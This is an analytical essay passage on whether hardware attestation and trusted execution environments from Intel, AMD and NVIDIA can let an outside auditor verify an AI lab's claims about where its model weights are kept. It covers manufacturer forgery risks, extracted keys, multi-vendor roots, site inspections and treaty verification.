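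With such a verifier, C can no longer fabricate a passing result. But Intel gets some of its reference values from the cloud companies. When Intel approves Google's closed firmware, it confirms only that the firmware is the version Google listed, so A still doesn't know what the firmware does.

A also depends on Intel for both the chip and the verdict. Intel's audit feature, Faithful Verification, provides cryptographic evidence that the verifier's own programs ran inside Intel TEEs and matched Intel's expected policy. This would help against an intruder who tampered with the service, but it would help little against Intel itself, which made the TEEs and wrote the policy. CENSUS notes that Intel can also derive the private key that certifies a machine's signing key, so a dishonest Intel could make an altered report look valid without tampering with the verifier.

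For a user who has already accepted Intel's root key, the more likely problem is a mistake. CENSUS found an apparently unintentional bug during its tests and advises users to compare each token with the original report. Users can also misread a token. By default, Intel issues a token even if the machine fails the customer's policies, and lists the failures in a separate field. Software that checks only Intel's signature would accept the failed machine unless the user had turned on an option that withholds the token.

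An auditor can avoid the service. CENSUS also verified reports itself, using open-source tools and the certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes. This takes more work but removes the need to trust one company's verdict, and seems the better choice for an auditor with the staff to do it.

Germany's federal cybersecurity office has added confidential computing to its criteria for cloud companies. Digital Policy Alert reports that the criteria will apply to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. According to a summary by KolTEQ, the criteria grade attestation from weak, where the provider manages it, to very strong, where the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment.

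### Whether partial protection is enough

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, these cloud products are superfluous, because they were meant to remove the need to trust the cloud company. Hurst counts more than 50 published attacks on TEEs since 2017 in Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, but he uses the technology himself and still recommends it. He argues that it should be judged by whether it lowers the risk. With a TEE, someone who has taken over a hypervisor needs a side channel, a device attached to the hardware or a compromised root key, all of which are much harder than reading the memory directly. ANSSI largely agrees, and recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as one layer of protection among several.

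This is a good argument for L. Most of the people who might steal its weights probably don't control a data centre, and L gains from anything that stops some of them. Hurst advises planning for the hardware's eventual failure by replacing secrets regularly, so that a compromised root key doesn't expose those already replaced. This advice is harder for L to follow, because it can replace an encryption key but not weights that somebody has already copied.

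The argument is weaker for A, who wants to know whether L's claim is true. Suppose that an honest lab can always produce valid reports, and let *f* be the chance that a lab whose claim is false can produce them too. By Bayes' rule, seeing valid reports multiplies A's odds that the claim is true by

1 / f

If only one in fifty false claims would come with valid reports, seeing valid reports raises the odds that a claim is true fiftyfold. If nine in ten would, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.1, and A learns almost nothing from the reports.

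The value of *f* depends on how the claim came to be false. A careless lab might run an outdated program or leave a known hole in its firmware, and valid reports with current reference values are good evidence against either mistake. A lab that sets out to deceive A, with help from whoever holds the machine, has far more ways to pass. Hurst concedes that the record of attacks matters most when the attacker has plenty of resources and privileged access to the infrastructure. Such an attacker is one unlikely possibility among many for L, but A's audit has to consider this case.

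Partial protection is still useful to A. A lab willing to exaggerate in a questionnaire may not be willing to tamper with hardware, especially if it would need accomplices at C. A cloud company with no stake in L also has little reason to help it lie. Eisoldt and colleagues observe that companies that pool their data often treat the cloud company as a neutral party and worry mainly about one another. A could treat C the same way, but would need to know who owns C, who can enter the building and where the machine is. As Hurst points out, an attestation report doesn't establish a machine's location or who has physical access to it, so A would have to find that out by other means, such as visiting the site.

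## The view that no single company or country should be the root

A site visit is a check that doesn't depend on V's key. Some AI governance researchers think A needs more checks of this kind, or signatures from several chip makers, before it relies on an attestation report. They are often thinking of a harder case than a commercial audit. If two rival states agreed to limit what their AI labs could do, A might be an inspector from one state, while L, C and V all answered to the other.

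Gloria Z considers this case in a June 2026 post, written for a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very powerful AI. The post doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. Gloria Z is hopeful about TEEs overall but worries most that outsiders can't inspect how the chips are designed and made. Until they can, Gloria Z argues, attestation only shifts trust to the hardware vendors. When national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, a secret backdoor or a deal with the vendor is no longer far-fetched, so Gloria Z considers it "likely unacceptable" to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country.

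Today's market does not meet that standard, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, the makers whose roots of trust matter most for attesting AI models, all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California.

Most proposed remedies either open V's work to inspection or require a second party's agreement before A believes a report. Each removes a party that A has to trust, but most also require A to trust a new one.

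### Publishing the software

Apple has built a large working example of a transparency log for AI. When an iPhone user's request is too demanding for the phone, Apple runs it on a server. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, Apple promises that nobody at the company can read these requests. The system protects the user's data instead of the weights, and the phone does the checking that A would do.

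Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log and publishes the compiled software within 90 days. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can decrypt it. Apple could still write a release that copies users' data, but it could not run that release secretly, because the measurement would have to appear in the log and researchers would expect the matching software. The 90-day window does mean that a dishonest release could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

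If L did the same, A would no longer have to worry about an employee slipping a special version onto one machine. A would still have to trust whoever compiled the software. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so outsiders have to study the rest in compiled form, which is slow. If the build were reproducible, A could compile the program itself and would no longer have to trust the builder. Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are still unusual. A common substitute is a build service such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the program and signs a statement about where it came from. With GitHub Actions, A would have to trust GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

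Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, reported that Apple had paid an outside researcher for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. This is some evidence that publication helps outsiders find flaws, although it also means Apple's own reviewers had missed this one.

A log does nothing to restrain V's root key, because a forged report could contain the measurement of a perfectly honest, publicly logged release.

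### Reviewing the firmware

A similar problem arises if the approved firmware contains a backdoor. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't detect the backdoor, so somebody has to read the code.

The framework has three levels of review: by the company's own staff, by outsiders to whom the company gives special access, or by anyone who wants to do it. Reviewers sign a certificate that identifies them and the exact component they examined. A can then see who vouched for the firmware, and attestation connects the reviewed version to the one on L's machine. The framework leaves the question of how to punish careless or dishonest reviewers to future work.

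In 2024, the makers' practices varied widely. Intel had published the code of its TDX module, the software that manages its confidential virtual machines, with extensive documentation and reproducible builds. AMD had published its equivalent firmware without basic documentation. AWS had released the results of an outside audit of its Nitro system, but the audit gave no technical guarantee that AWS was using the designs the auditors saw.

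Review by anyone appeals to rival states because each can send the code to its own experts. It removes V's programmers from the list only to the extent that those experts can recognise a backdoor, and their ability to do so may be limited. Open-source software has contained serious vulnerabilities even though anyone could inspect the code. Review by selected outsiders is weaker because they often have financial ties to V, as paid reviewers, suppliers or customers. Neither kind of review removes V's hardware designers from the list.

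The *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* also reports a survey of more than 800 non-experts, who became more comfortable sharing data as transparency increased. Their comfort doesn't show that they were safer, and some misunderstood what transparency provides. One more minute of explanation cut the rate of misconceptions by at least half.

### Opening up the chip

Each chip that can attest has a small section that holds its identity key and checks the first firmware to run. OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for this section, so anyone can search them for a backdoor. In a post, Gloria Z says some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. The post compares them with encryption methods and the Linux kernel, which became public partly because people who distrusted one another all depended on them.

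*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. One is a proposed "guarantee processor", which would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and record what the chip does. Its designers recommend building it from OpenTitan or Caliptra so that the public can audit the part that does the checking.

If a chip's design is open, A no longer has to trust the designer but still has to trust the factory. According to the *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework*, there appears to be no scalable way to verify that a piece of hardware matches its design. A can compile software from source and compare the result bit by bit, but it cannot do this with a chip.

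A laboratory could take apart a random sample of chips instead. If somebody has altered one chip in a shipment of 10,000, a laboratory that destroys 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling is a good way to catch V altering every chip it sells, but L may need only one altered chip to deceive A.

### Where the keys come from

Even a flawless chip is of little use to A if somebody has kept a copy of its key. Chip makers generate the keys and fuse them into the chips, and Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

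A chip can instead derive a key from the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves between chips, even when they share a design. A circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a number that stays the same for one chip but differs from every other chip's. The chip can compute its private key from this number whenever it starts, so V never has to handle the key. Gloria Z treats this as the exception to the rule that A has to trust somebody about where a key came from.

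That seems too generous. A PUF protects against a factory worker who copies keys, but somebody still has to tell A that a given public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on a laptop. If V does this, V can still lie. A could send someone to record each chip's public key when it is first started, but that would be a lot of work for a large fleet. Ansari also cites a warning that using PUFs to identify chips needs more research on security and feasibility.

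*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a cruder way to use physical variation that requires no key from the maker. A program that an ordinary customer can run measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to fetch data from different parts of the GPU's memory. On one GPU, the pattern of these times barely changed over six hours at full load, and it distinguished that GPU from another of the same generation with 100% accuracy. However, the two GPUs were different products, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model.

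Someone from A who had measured a GPU in person could use this to recognise it remotely later. This would show that L hadn't swapped the GPU, but not that its firmware was trustworthy or its memory protected. Alpay and Alpay regard the maker's own attestation as stronger wherever the hardware offers it.

A could also ask to watch while V creates and certifies its keys. Apple uses observers at a later stage, when it certifies finished servers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. At the data centre, several teams check the server against independent records while an observer from outside the company monitors them. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's key. Users' phones won't send anything to a server without this certificate.

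The accounting firm EY audits this process, and Apple publishes a report every quarter covering the previous twelve months. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) describes five checks that each server must pass and a rule that several people must take part. EY found the controls effective but did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the sites. Under the report's notice, most outsiders may not rely on it, so A would probably have to hire its own auditor.

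If V let A's observers into the room, a corrupt employee at V would find it much harder to certify a fake chip, and V itself would have to deceive or recruit the observers to do so. But the observers can vouch only for what they saw, and anyone with another copy of the root key could sign certificates on a different day. It would be better to generate the root key in front of the observers and split it into shares, with the observers holding one that V needs to sign anything. V might well refuse, since the observers could then stop it from shipping working products.

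### Requiring two makers to agree

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would start running some requests in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. This put Apple in a position more like A's, because for those requests it no longer made the chips or controlled the building. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation must also lead back to at least two roots from independent vendors.

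Google, Intel and NVIDIA all supply roots. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's Titan chip helps protect the start-up process and the rest of the platform, while Intel's and NVIDIA's features isolate the data during use. Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host, so outsiders can inspect code that cloud companies usually keep private. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

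To fool a check of this kind, somebody has to subvert two makers. How much harder that is depends on what might subvert them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each root has a 5% chance of being subverted. If the causes have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as an order from a government with power over both makers. Let *s* be the chance of the shared cause, and let *r* be the chance that a given root fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then

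P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) × r²

With *s* at 4% and *r* at about 1%, the second root reduces A's risk from 5% to about 4%, whereas A might have expected it to fall to 0.25%.

Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. Apple's rule could therefore protect very well against a thief or a corrupt employee at one of them, but much less well against anything that can reach all three at once. A treaty inspector would want at least one root from a maker in another country, preferably a country whose government would gain from exposing a forgery.

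This calculation applies only if both roots attest to the same fact. In an ordinary machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, each maker attests only to its own chip, so the same illustrative figures give a different result.

| Causes of failure | Both roots fail | At least one root fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 4 of the 5 points shared | About 4% | About 6% |

A wants to be in the middle column, where a false report needs two bad roots. L has more reason to worry about the right-hand column, because each extra chip that handles its weights is another chip that might leak them. Both can be satisfied if the second root measures the machine without handling the weights. The second root has to make the measurement itself, because if it only signs the first chip's report, a false report from that chip will carry both signatures.

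Apple hasn't shared control of the software either, since its devices accept only programs that Apple has approved, whoever made the hardware. If L copied this arrangement, A would have stronger evidence about which program was running but would still have to review what L had written.

### Checks that need no vendor's key

None of these remedies would reveal a copy of the weights outside the attested machines. Gloria Z points out that a host can start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring, and that the attested one cannot detect it.

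To show that even a little hidden computing would matter under a treaty, Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of this capacity went to undeclared training, it would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Weight custody leaves even less room for error, because running a stolen or undeclared copy of a very large model may take only one server with eight GPUs, and storing it takes none.

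Governance researchers therefore want to monitor the building as well as the chips. A large part of the appeal is that the equipment can come from A or from a supplier A trusts.

A network monitor that counted the data leaving the site would detect the sudden transfer of a trillion-weight model, or about 1,000 gigabytes, even if the data were encrypted. But L could mix the weights in with ordinary traffic at one megabyte per second and finish in less than twelve days. A could insist on a connection too slow for this, since, as Gloria Z notes, a cable's capacity physically limits what can leave through it. That would be practical for an isolated research site but probably not for a busy public service. Monitoring would also miss any copy that left through an undeclared cable, on a disk that somebody carried out, or before A installed the monitor.

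Large training runs use a lot of electricity for a long time. BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. Power meters can already give a rough idea of how much computing a site is doing, but on their own they can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. Software that combines power and network readings with other data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

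For a custody claim, a power meter could show that servers L described as idle were busy, or that the site had more servers than L had declared. It could not show which model the servers were running. It also would not help find a stored copy, because a disk uses about the same power whatever is on it.

**Location and memory tests.** A can estimate where a GPU is by timing messages to it from computers in known places. A host can delay its replies but can't make signals travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the machine is nearby. Alpay and Alpay used 168 such computers to place a rented GPU within 44 kilometres of the data centre where it was supposed to be, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. Combined with the GPU's timing pattern, this would make it harder for L to answer from a different machine. A still wouldn't know which building the GPU was in, and Alpay and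 Alpay accept that a host with physical control can refuse to run the test.

Gloria Z describes another test, in which A has a GPU do a quick calculation using a particular part of the weights. If that part isn't already in the GPU's memory, the GPU can't return the result in time. This could catch L swapping one model for another, but a correct result only shows that the declared copy is where L said it was.

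Inspectors visiting a site can count the servers, check their serial numbers against a register, examine seals, look for undeclared cables and find out who has keys to the building. Ansari rates site inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and inspectors can't be there all the time. The most demanding published scheme for AI audits includes short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests, and its designers don't think it is feasible yet.

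Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is too much to expect. The approach follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and accounts for the material in them. The comparison is less helpful for custody than it seems, because stealing uranium reduces the stock, while copying L's weights leaves the original in place. The copy also fits on a disk that an inspector could easily overlook.

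L could let outside assessors work inside the lab for months at a time, with access similar to its employees'. Their reports would be more useful to A if L couldn't veto them, although L would probably insist on removing trade secrets before publication.

Such assessors could help A with the parts of L's claim that the hardware can't support. If custody were within their scope, they could read the key service's logs, ask who can change its rules, and find out whether engineers keep spare copies of the weights for testing. They might also hear from a worried employee. But they would depend on L for much of what they saw, and a small group at L that wanted to keep a secret copy presumably wouldn't tell them. If they found no extra copies, that would be decent evidence that L hadn't left any through carelessness, but weaker evidence that nobody was deliberately hiding one. L also has to consider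 that each assessor with wide access could leak something.

### Cost, time and the auditor

These measures cost money, and the companies that would pay for them may get little in return. Gloria Z expects customers' demand for private AI services to push companies towards better auditing, but sees little commercial benefit in withstanding a hostile state. The *Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* adds that smaller organisations may give up on transparency altogether. Apple is not a typical case, because it is rich and designs its own chips. But some of the checks are fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of servers that could check the locations of AI chips.

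New hardware also takes a long time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features for their chips, and then another four years would pass before enough of the chips were in use. Labs will probably release many generations of models in those five and a half to eight years. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced types of chip, so supervising them all was at least conceivable, but Ansari thinks this opportunity is shrinking, which is a reason to hurry.

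Inspections and basic power monitoring are already possible, and public logs need no new chips. Starting with these methods makes sense, although they provide much less evidence than a trustworthy chip would about what a particular machine is doing with the weights.

Even with enough money and time, somebody would still have to do the inspecting. Gloria Z objects that if V opened its factories to an auditor, A would only be transferring its trust to the auditor. This is right, but the transfer may still be worthwhile because A can choose its auditor, whereas it has almost no say in who makes L's chips. A can also use several auditors from rival countries, who would be unlikely to cover up the same lie.

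In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that hardware checks will probably need a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites figures that put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. Most other governments have no large domestic chip maker or cloud company, so a shared inspectorate might be their only way to check anything.

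Such a body would need permission from V and V's government to enter the rooms where V designs chips and signs certificates. Inspectors from a rival country would be as strongly motivated to look for trade secrets as for backdoors. V would therefore try to limit what they saw, and might show them too little for their approval to mean much.

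## What a manufacturer could falsify and who would notice

Inspectors would need to see different things inside V depending on which secrets V builds into its chips and which ones it keeps. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each handle these secrets differently, which affects how V could deceive A and what traces the deception would leave.

### What each maker puts in its chips

A chip's secrets have to stay stored when the power is off. Makers often store them in fuses, tiny conductors that the factory burns out in a pattern. *Last barrier destroyed*, a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, explains that nobody can rewrite a fuse, because the current destroys the conductor. C therefore can't give a chip a new identity, and V can't replace a stolen identity.

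NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the GPU uses this key by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the hardware and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. When the GPU starts, it computes an attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which then signs the reports. The chain continues through the identity key's own certificate and three more, the last of which is NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies those three, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.

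NVIDIA says it keeps the public half of the identity key to issue the certificate. This suggests that NVIDIA doesn't keep the private half, but it isn't a promise to delete that half.

Intel is more open about keeping a copy of a secret key for each processor. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* describes the process, based on older documentation for SGX, an Intel TEE that protects single programs. Intel generates a "root provisioning key" for each processor, burns it into the fuses and stores a copy in a protected data centre. The fuses also hold a "root sealing key", which Intel doesn't store. The processor derives a certification key from these two keys, and Intel signs a certificate for it. The certification key then certifies the key that signs reports. TDX, Intel's newer system for whole virtual machines, uses SGX programs to sign its reports, so it depends on the same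 kind of key.

According to heise online, the certification key requires both root keys, which would mean Intel can't compute it alone. CENSUS, the security company that tested Google's machines, says Intel can. A should assume CENSUS is right, because if heise online is wrong and A believes it, A will trust a safeguard that doesn't exist.

AMD's design makes the role of firmware easiest to see. In Powell's account, each processor computes its attestation key as

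key = KDF(chip secret, boot loader version, security OS version, SEV-SNP firmware version, microcode version)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that mixes its inputs so that nobody can work out the secret from the key. Microcode is the low-level code that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions. If any version number changes, the key changes too, and AMD's online service supplies a certificate for the new key. Powell doesn't say whether AMD keeps a copy of each chip's secret. But unless each chip sends AMD its new public key after an update, AMD must hold the secret or something computed from it to issue that certificate.

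| | NVIDIA H100 | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | Private identity key | Root provisioning key and root sealing key | Chip secret |
| What the maker says it keeps | The public key | The provisioning key only | Powell doesn't say |
| After a firmware update | The chip certifies its own new attestation key | Intel certifies a new certification key | AMD certifies a new attestation key |
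| What the verifier gets from the maker | Revocation status and reference values | Certificates, revocation lists and the security status of firmware versions | Certificates and revocation lists |

### Certifying a chip that does not exist

V can invent a machine by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer and signing a certificate for it in the usual form. V can then produce reports containing any measurements and whatever nonce A sends. L runs the model on an unprotected machine. If the forged report contains the unprotected machine's public key, A's encrypted questions will reach that machine and get sensible answers.

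A would see a complete certificate chain, the right measurements and a model that behaves as expected. If A's verifier checks whether the certificate is still valid, it queries V's own service.

On a GPU server, L might need help from only one maker. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it goes to the GPU, and fully controls the GPU's configuration. If Intel or AMD vouched for a processor that didn't exist, L could attach a real NVIDIA GPU to an unprotected processor, and the GPU's report would be genuine.

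The best defence is a visit, during which an inspector could ask to see the machine behind a report, disconnect it from the network and have it answer a fresh nonce. With AMD processors, the inspector could also check that every chip identifier in L's reports belongs to a machine in the building. These checks destroy nothing, unlike taking chips apart, so A could check every machine instead of a sample.

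V could also enter every device certificate in a public log. The false certificate would then have to appear there too, and anyone with V's production records could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips. A can't simply ask somebody else to issue the certificates. For the separate security chips that help protect its servers, NVIDIA (2026) supports only certificates that lead back to its own root.

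### Signing firmware that misreports

V could instead supply firmware that makes a real chip report the approved measurement regardless of what software L has loaded. The chip would pass an inspection because it exists and its certificate is genuine.

Whether A could notice depends on how the chip computes its key. In AMD's formula, the key depends on the firmware's version numbers, not its contents. If AMD signed a legitimate firmware file and a malicious one with the same version numbers, a chip would have the same key with either.

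An H100's attestation key depends on measurements of its firmware, so a change to the measured part should change the key. A could record each GPU's key and ask for an explanation if it changed without an announced update. This wouldn't help if L had used the rigged firmware from the beginning, or if the rigged code was in a part that doesn't affect the key.

Still, V would have to give L a file, and that file could leak. Gu and colleagues describe how the driver places some of the H100's firmware in ordinary, unprotected memory before the GPU loads it. An honest C could copy the firmware from there and would then have dishonest code with V's valid signature, though V could still claim that somebody had stolen the signing key.

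Someone would also have to recognise the code as dishonest. Most of the firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, had trouble establishing even basic facts about it. For example, an NVIDIA talk attributed attestation to one processor inside the GPU, while NVIDIA's patents attributed it to another.

Gu and colleagues also scanned the window through which the host can read the GPU's control registers. With protection on, 99.78% of the readings were zero, but 1,042 were not. No public documentation explains what each register does, and they asked NVIDIA why the host can still read these values. Nothing they found suggests a backdoor. But if skilled researchers struggle to describe the normal product, they could easily miss a few lines of malicious code.

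### Publishing false reference values or revocation status

The manufacturer could also leave the chip alone and falsify the information a verifier checks the chip's report against. Suppose a GPU runs firmware with a serious vulnerability. The report lists the firmware's true measurement, but the manufacturer has published that measurement as an approved value, so the check passes. Or suppose the manufacturer has revoked a certificate, but its status service still reports the certificate as valid.

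An H100's report has room for 64 measurements. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads a signed file of approved values for each from NVIDIA, and compares the report's measurements with them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists separate cloud services that host these files, verify reports and check whether a file's certificate is still valid.

A can run its own verifier, but this doesn't remove all of NVIDIA's influence. Intel's Trust Authority can verify NVIDIA's GPUs locally, but Intel notes that the local version still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

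Secret Network's *Trust Model* describes the blockchain project's verifier. The verifier stores fixed copies of Intel's and AMD's root certificates, so someone who impersonated those companies' websites couldn't substitute false ones. NVIDIA doesn't publish the root certificate for its verification service, so the verifier relies on an ordinary secure web connection to NVIDIA instead.

This way of cheating probably leaves the best evidence of any available to V. The report contains the true measurement, and V has signed the file that lists it as approved. If A keeps both, anyone who later learns that the firmware was bad can show that V vouched for it, although V may say the approval was a mistake.

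False revocation answers are harder to catch because each verifier asks separately. V could tell A that a certificate is good and tell everyone else that it isn't. A could have a third party ask the same question, then compare the answers. Using saved data would avoid answers tailored to A, but NVIDIA warns that saved data may be out of date.

V can use the same services to make an honest machine fail attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that users must switch to another driver or firmware version once NVIDIA has revoked the one they are using. L therefore depends on V too, because a dispute between them could leave L unable to prove a true claim.

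### Keeping copies of device secrets

If V keeps a copy of a chip's secret, it can compute the chip's keys and sign reports as that chip. A would see a report that appears to come from a real chip, perhaps one that A's inspectors have already visited. V wouldn't need to issue a new certificate or sign any firmware, so it would leave no unusual record outside the company.

This is the hardest of V's powers to detect. An inspector who watches the chip answer a nonce learns that the chip has the key, but not whether anyone else has it. If the forger was careless, A might receive two contradictory reports that appear to come from one chip, but A seems more likely to find out through a leak from inside V.

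Manufacturers have innocent reasons to keep copies of these secrets. A maker that can compute a chip's future keys can certify them after a firmware update without recalling the chip. Intel stores its copies in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. The module protects the secrets quite well against a thief or a single corrupt employee, but Intel itself decides what the module may do with them.

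### When the maker is honest but fails

Mistakes can give some of these powers to other people. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when they checked the signature on new microcode (CVE-2024-56161). Someone with administrator control of the host could write malicious microcode that the processor would accept as AMD's own. C, or an intruder who had taken over C's systems, could therefore have done what only AMD was supposed to be able to do, and A would still have seen a genuine chip with a genuine certificate.

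Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, a review of hardware flaws from 2023 to 2025, lists forged microcode among the flaws that can lead to a persistent compromise. Intel competes with AMD and uses the review to promote its own security record, but the classification is reasonable because microcode runs beneath all the software that A can inspect.

In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted an Intel root provisioning key, after about seven years of getting into protected parts of Intel's processors. He said the root sealing key was also compromised, and that the two keys together were SGX's root of trust.

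Intel (2024) replied that the extracted key was still encrypted and would work only for that one machine even if someone decrypted it. Ermolov had physical access to the machine, which lacked Intel's latest fixes and a protection that its manufacturer should have turned on. Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, found less of a dispute than the headlines suggested, because Ermolov agreed that the keys were encrypted. Lauverjat's employer, Mithril Security, had built a product on SGX.

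The remaining protection was the "global wrapping key", which encrypts the fused keys. Intel builds this key into the processor's circuitry, and all chips made from the same mask (the template for the circuit) share it. Lauverjat expected the wrapping key to be far harder to extract, but warned that anyone who obtained it along with the encrypted keys could forge attestations.

In March 2025, researchers at Positive Technologies said they had extracted another key that protects Intel's fuses. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) again attributed this to old flaws and incomplete work by a computer manufacturer. On 31 March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the global wrapping key itself from an Intel Gemini Lake processor.

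Intel (2026) said that this affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and that TDX was unaffected. These are Celeron and Pentium Silver chips for cheap computers, and no lab would run a large model on one, so the result is not evidence that anyone can forge a report from a TDX server. But within 19 months an outsider had overcome the protection meant to make the first set of keys useless.

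A verifier that accepts SGX reports from any genuine Intel chip might accept a forgery made with an old laptop's keys. Lauverjat suggested in 2024 that verifiers could block the affected processors, and A could go further by accepting only the processor models that L says it uses.

### How makers recover, and when they can't

After discovering a flaw, the manufacturer normally repairs the firmware and raises its version number. Once the cloud operator installs the repair, the chip computes a new key and gets a certificate for it. The manufacturer then marks the old version as unsafe. A thief who has only the old key can't sign for the new version, so whoever checks the attestation is protected if they insist on the new version.

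A has to look at the right version number, though. According to Powell, AMD's reports distinguish the firmware that is running now ("current"), the oldest version to which the machine can return ("committed") and the one that C chooses to show ("reported"). They always satisfy

reported ≤ committed ≤ current

C may report an older version for a while so that customers have time to adjust. If only the current version contains the repair, C could pass A's check and then go back to the flawed version, so A should look for the repair in the committed version. But a thief with an old key could write anything in the committed version field. A should therefore also require the repair in the reported version, which is harder to fake because it has to match the certificate of the key that signed the report.

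Makers may also be slow to mark the old version as unsafe. SGX.Fail, a 2022 academic study of SGX's failures, found that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public, so their reports continued to pass.

V has a commercial reason for the delay. If it rejected every unrepaired machine on the day it announced a flaw, customers who hadn't had time to install the repair would lose their service. A can keep its own list of known flaws and refuse the affected versions immediately, although L may then complain that it fails A's check while passing V's.

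New firmware doesn't help if somebody has stolen the secret in the fuses, because the thief can put the new version number into the same calculation and compute the new key. A fused secret cannot be replaced, as Lauverjat notes, so V can only revoke the chip. If the thief also has a key that many chips share, V may have to revoke every chip of that model.

V would be under great pressure not to revoke a GPU that labs had bought by the hundred thousand, because doing so would make a lot of very expensive hardware useless for attestation. Revoking an old laptop processor would upset few customers, but even for the Gemini Lake chips, Intel announced only that its attestation service would refer to an updated security advisory, and didn't announce a revocation.

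### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

A flaw in a signature scheme could be worse than a stolen key, because a forger could sign as V without access to V's computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

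The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers. They informed the US government and are withholding their methods.

They named no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that anyone can forge an attestation report. But attestation uses older schemes. Each H100 has a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. SGX signs with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, according to Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*. AMD's processors also sign their reports with ECDSA, and AMD's root key uses RSA, an older scheme that is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard.

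If one of these schemes failed badly enough, a forger could certify chips that do not exist or sign false firmware, and V's records would contain no trace of it. Revoking a false certificate would achieve little because the forger could make another. Older reports would also lose value, since a forger could write a new report, date it last year, and nobody could distinguish it from a genuine one. L can reduce this problem now by entering its reports in a transparency log. If other people keep copies of the log, they can show that the reports existed before the scheme failed.

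The schemes would be much harder to replace in chips than in software. The NSA (2026), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, warned on 2 December that owners may find it difficult or impossible to update firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust after buying a device. Some may have to replace the hardware.

V could create a post-quantum root key and distribute it to verifiers fairly easily. On a processor like AMD's, new firmware might be able to turn the chip secret into a post-quantum attestation key. But the first code a chip runs is usually permanent, and so is the method it uses to check the firmware that loads next. An old chip would keep accepting firmware signed under the old scheme, including forged firmware, so a complete repair would probably require new chips.

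The H100's identity key is itself an elliptic-curve key, which adds a further difficulty. NVIDIA would have to recognise each genuine GPU by its old key before issuing a new certificate, and do so before anyone could forge the old signatures.

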